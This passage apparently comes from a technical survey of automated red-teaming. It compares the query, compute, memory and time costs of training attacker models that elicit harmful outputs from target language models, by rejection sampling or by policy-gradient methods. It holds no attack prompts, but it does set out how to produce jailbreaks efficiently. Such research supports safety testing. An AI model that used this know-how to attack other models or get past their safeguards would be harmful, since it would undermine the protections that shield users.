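The 0.07 percent is also too small to give a reliable ratio. It represents about two successful prompts across three runs of 1,024 prompts each, and one more success would have cut the ratio by about a third. Calculated the same way, the ratio is about 120 for Mistral-7B and 40 for gemma-3-4b-it. It is undefined for Llama-3.2-3B because none of the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded.

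## What each method costs

One method may look better than another only because it used more queries to the target model or more computing time. Few studies of attacker models report both amounts, so this section first lists what developers pay for.

### The ledger

| Cost | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker generation | A large pool in each round | A new batch for each update |
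| Target queries | One per attack, including discarded ones, plus any retests | One per attack, including groups that carry no signal |
| Judge calls | One per answer, plus any re-scoring | One per answer, before the update |
| Gradient steps | On the kept attacks, often in several passes | On successes and failures, in one or a few passes |
| Memory | One model at a time, if necessary | Attacker, target and judge, often with a reference model and a value model |
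| Tuning runs | Many settings can share one stored pool | Each new setting needs new attacks |
| Waiting for fresh attacks | Once per round | Once per update |

Both methods generate and test many attacks that they never train on. In the DeepMind study, more than 96 percent of the questions failed, and the filter discarded them. Tava's GRPO runs sent 1,536 attacks to the target for each update but trained on at most 512 of them. Measuring the attacker's progress during training took another 5,824 attacks per run, or 16 percent on top of the training attacks.

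Developers can send the target fewer queries by removing duplicate and malformed attacks first. Perez and colleagues sampled until they had 500,000 different, valid questions, so their attacker wrote more questions than the target answered.

### Which costs dominate

When the target model is large, generating its answers takes far more computation than training the attacker. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter to read or write a token, and six to train on it. Suppose an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters writes attacks of 50 tokens, and a target with 70 billion parameters writes answers of 300 tokens. Writing one answer then takes about 70 times as much computation as writing the attack and training on it once. Extra training passes over stored attacks add very little by comparison, which favours rejection sampling, but only if it doesn't need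 many more answers from the target.

When the target is much smaller than the attacker and judge, using a smaller attacker or a judge that needs less compute may save more compute than sending fewer queries. In Tava's setup, for example, the attacker had 14 billion parameters and the judge 13 billion, while the target had fewer than 4 billion.

Target queries can cost far more than everything else if each call is billed. Suppose an answer costs half a cent and a GPU costs $2 an hour. One of Tava's runs, with 36,864 training attacks, would cost about $180 in target queries, and the DeepMind pool would cost $2,500. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, the GFlowNet search sent about 320,000 new prompts to the target five times each. Those 1.6 million answers would cost $8,000, and the GPU time about $83.

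Longer conversations require more answers from the target, and each answer takes more computation because the target has to process everything that came before. With 100-token messages and 300-token replies, the target generates five times as many tokens in a five-turn conversation as in a single exchange, but processes 45 times as many input tokens (4,500 instead of 100). Storing the processed history between turns avoids most of the repeated processing, although a provider may still charge for some of it.

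The cost of training CoFiBreak depended heavily on the choice of target. Song and colleagues report spending about $24 per run on calls to OpenAI's models for labelling strategies and computing diversity rewards. The strategy judge read each conversation in a single call, which kept the number of calls down. The $24 excludes the four B200 GPUs they used, and they ran the target on their own hardware. Training took about 35,000 conversations, so at five messages each and half a cent per answer, a paid target would have added about $870.

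### Waiting for fresh attacks

Filtering is easy to run in parallel. All the attacks in a pool come from the same attacker, so a hundred machines can each generate and test a hundredth of them without waiting for an update. A policy-gradient trainer can also spread each batch over many machines, but it needs the scores before it can update the attacker, and the updated attacker should generate the next batch.

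With enough machines, the minimum training time is the number of batches multiplied by the time one batch takes. If the target needs ten seconds to answer, the total wait is ten seconds for one round of filtering, four minutes for 24 GRPO updates, and almost 14 hours for the 5,000 updates of the GFlowNet search. The wait depends more on the number of updates than on the algorithm. It is short for a GRPO run with a few large batches, and longer for filtering that resamples very often.

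Zhang and colleagues chose rejection sampling for HARM because online methods such as PPO spend so much time generating conversations. Each turn has to wait for the target's last reply, so a batch of five-turn conversations takes at least five times as long as a batch of single prompts. If a batch of single prompts takes ten seconds, 5,000 updates on five-turn conversations would take at least 69 hours.

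HARM's method saves time but may not reduce the number of queries to the target. With eight candidate messages at each of five turns, the target writes 40 answers to produce five training messages. Eight complete five-turn conversations would also need 40 answers, but a policy-gradient method could train on all 40 of the attacker's messages. HARM did not run reinforcement learning for comparison, so we don't know how much time its method saves.

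Zhang and colleagues' argument is also weaker for attackers that write all their messages in advance, as SEMA's and CoFiBreak's do, than for attackers that read each reply before writing the next message. An attacker that writes in advance doesn't have to wait between turns, although the target still has to answer the messages in order. CoFiBreak also made only 102 updates.

Policy-gradient trainers can reduce waiting by generating the next batch of attacks while they train on the current one. Those attacks then come from a slightly older version of the attacker, which PPO's probability ratio can partly correct for.

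### Memory

PPO usually needs more memory than GRPO because it trains a value model alongside the attacker. PPO and GRPO often also keep a frozen reference model for the KL penalty. Rejection sampling doesn't need a value model or a reference model.

The difference is largest when developers train all of a model's weights. A common setup takes 16 bytes per trained parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the optimiser's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes two bytes. For an attacker with 7 billion parameters and a value model of the same size, this gives:

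| | PPO | GRPO | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 112 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Value model | 112 GB | – | – |
| Reference model | 14 GB | 14 GB | – |
| Total | 238 GB | 126 GB | 112 GB |

GRPO without a KL penalty needs no reference model, so it takes the same amount of memory as filtering. These totals leave out the target, the judge and the working memory for processing text. A 7-billion-parameter target and a judge of the same size would add 28 GB if they stayed loaded during training. Filtering can avoid that by loading the attacker, the target and the judge one at a time.

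LoRA removes most of the difference in memory use between the methods, because only the small set of added weights needs gradients and optimiser memory. Tava needed no extra memory for his reference model, because switching off the added weights turns the attacker back into the original model. A PPO value model can also share the frozen weights, so developers who use LoRA have less reason to choose GRPO over PPO to save memory.

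### Measured training times

Lee and colleagues published the most detailed comparison. They trained GPT-2 attackers with 124 million parameters against Llama-2-7b-chat on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Both models are old, so the absolute times are mainly of historical interest.

| Training | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 days 7 h 24 min | 77.73 GB |
| PPO with novelty reward | 4 days 7 h 22 min | 79.87 GB |
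| GFlowNet search | 1 day 17 h 37 min | 77.73 GB |
| Fine-tuning on the filtered attacks | 1 h 58 min | 37.25 GB |

The last row covers only the final fine-tuning, after the GFlowNet search had collected the attacks, so it doesn't show how long rejection sampling takes. The two stages together took 43 hours and 35 minutes.

The gradient steps were fast. In two hours, the final stage made 1,000 steps with 2,048 examples each, or about 227 passes over the 9,021 filtered attacks. It processed 3.2 times as many training examples as the GFlowNet search in about a twentieth of the time. At the same speed, the gradient steps in the search would have taken around 37 minutes, less than 2 percent of its running time. The true share was probably higher, since small batches are less efficient, but most of the search's time must have gone into writing attacks, answering them and scoring the answers.

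Plain rejection sampling might have collected its data much faster. Developers could try each of the 320,000 prompts once, then try only the successful ones four more times. At the 8.1 percent success rate of few-shot prompting on this target, that would take about 424,000 answers instead of 1.6 million. If the time depended only on the number of answers, collecting the data would take about 11 hours. This would miss good attacks that failed on their first trial.

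The other rows are hard to compare. The GFlowNet replayed about half of each batch from memory, along with the scores for those prompts, which would make it up to twice as fast as a method that needs new answers for every prompt. REINFORCE took three times as long, so something else must also have differed. It may have been the number of updates, which Lee and colleagues do not report for REINFORCE or PPO. It may also have been the length of the answers, since a successful attack usually gets a longer answer than a refusal.

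PPO used only 2.1 GB more memory than REINFORCE. This fits the calculation above, because a second trained model of GPT-2's size needs about 2 GB. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the same design would need more than 100 GB extra.

In *Active Attacks*, training an attacker against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took 22 hours and 34 minutes and used 74.54 GB of memory. Retraining the target between rounds added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6 percent, and used 25.39 GB. This is little extra computation for the gain in variety, but the amount would grow with the size of the target. Developers also need access to the target's weights, or to a similar model they can retrain in its place.

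### Reusing data and tuning

A stored pool lets developers change the score threshold, the rule for duplicates, the learning rate or the number of passes without querying the target again. Perez and colleagues compared five learning rates, none of which needed new answers from the target. For A2C, each of the three KL settings needed its own training run with new attacks.

This advantage is greatest in the first round. Later pools come from the fine-tuned attacker, so changing a first-round setting means collecting those pools again. Developers also can't use stored attacks to test changes to the temperature or the attacker's instructions, because these affect which attacks end up in the pool.

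PPO has more settings to tune, including the clipping range, the batch size, the number of passes, the learning rates of two models, and the weights on the KL penalty and any novelty reward. Developers also need repeated runs to check that a setting's better results aren't due to chance. The main comparison by Zheng and colleagues used 1.5 million target queries, not counting the ablations. This was feasible because GPT-2 runs on a single consumer graphics card. With a paid target at half a cent per answer, the same number of queries would cost $7,500.

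Reusing stored attacks on a new target saves time but not necessarily queries to the target. Re-scoring all 320,000 prompts from the GFlowNet search five times each would take as many answers from the new target as the original search took from the old one, although developers could test the prompts in parallel. They can reduce the number of queries by first removing prompts that fail the fluency threshold, which does not depend on the target.

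### How much data the methods used

The DeepMind study and Tava's first study give some idea of how many target queries each method may need:

| | DeepMind, one round of filtering | Tava, GRPO, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries for training | 500,000 | 36,864 per run |
| Successful attacks | 18,444 | About 12,300, 6,400 and 9,300 |
| Queries per success | 27 | 3.0, 5.8 and 4.0 |
| Attacks used in gradient steps | About 16,600 | About 12,200 per run |

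The DeepMind pool took as many target queries as 13 or 14 of Tava's runs. GRPO's apparent advantage by this count comes mostly from the fact that the DeepMind attacker did not learn while it was collecting data. Tava's attackers started at a similar success rate, about 4 percent, and if they had stayed there, 36,864 queries would have produced only about 1,550 successes. An attacker trained over several rounds of filtering also improves between pools, so it would need fewer queries per success than the DeepMind attacker did.

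The tasks, judges and model sizes also differed. The DeepMind attacker could ask any question and succeeded if the reply was offensive, whereas Tava's attackers had to elicit specific harmful behaviours from a target that was learning to refuse. The numbers therefore can't be used to rank filtering and GRPO, even roughly.

Successes also differ in how useful they are. The DeepMind questions all differed, at least in their exact wording, but Tava's totals can include repeats. In his tests, the share of near-duplicates among attacks on the same goal rose from at most 4.5 percent before training to between 13 and 21 percent by the end of training. The cost per success can therefore be low partly because the attacker has learned to repeat similar attacks.

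### A fairer measure of cost

A better measure would be the number of distinct successful attacks per target query and per GPU-hour. To compare two methods, researchers would use the same target and goals and count three things:

- D, the number of distinct successful attacks. A success should work again on a retest and convince a judge that neither method trained against. Two attacks on the same goal count as one if they use the same strategy in much the same way.
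- Q, all target queries, including discarded attacks, tuning runs and runs that failed.
- H, all GPU-hours for the attacker, the judge and any target that the researchers run themselves.

They would then report both D/Q and D/H, since the two can favour different methods. Here is an invented example:

| | Filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| GPU-hours | 20 | 50 |
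| Distinct successful attacks | 600 | 400 |
| Distinct attacks per 1,000 queries | 6 | 10 |
| Distinct attacks per GPU-hour | 30 | 8 |

Which method is cheaper depends on who runs the target model. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and the developers pay half a cent for each of the target's answers, a distinct attack costs 90 cents with rejection sampling and 75 cents with GRPO. If the developers run the target on their own machines and the GPU-hours already include it, a distinct attack costs 7 cents with rejection sampling and 25 cents with GRPO.

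A single ratio can still mislead. New kinds of attack become harder to find as the search goes on, so a method that stops early will look efficient. Researchers should therefore plot D against Q and H, as Song and colleagues did when they plotted the number of distinct strategies against the number of successful attacks. They put each method's successes in random order 80 times and averaged the counts, so the order of the attacks did not affect the curve.

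Which successful attacks count also depends on what the developers want. If they need attacks for safety training, every distinct success from the search counts, including those from early versions of the attacker. If they want an attacker for testing future models, only the finished attacker's successes count, and they can spread the training cost over all the tests they expect to run.

Once trained, an attacker takes little compute to use. Song and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds and 666 tokens per attack for CoFiBreak. Crescendo, which prompts an untrained model to adapt each message to the target's replies, took 2.6 seconds, 11 model calls and 26,536 tokens. The compute needed to run a trained attacker depends on its size and the length of its attacks, so neither rejection sampling nor policy gradients has an inherent advantage at this stage.
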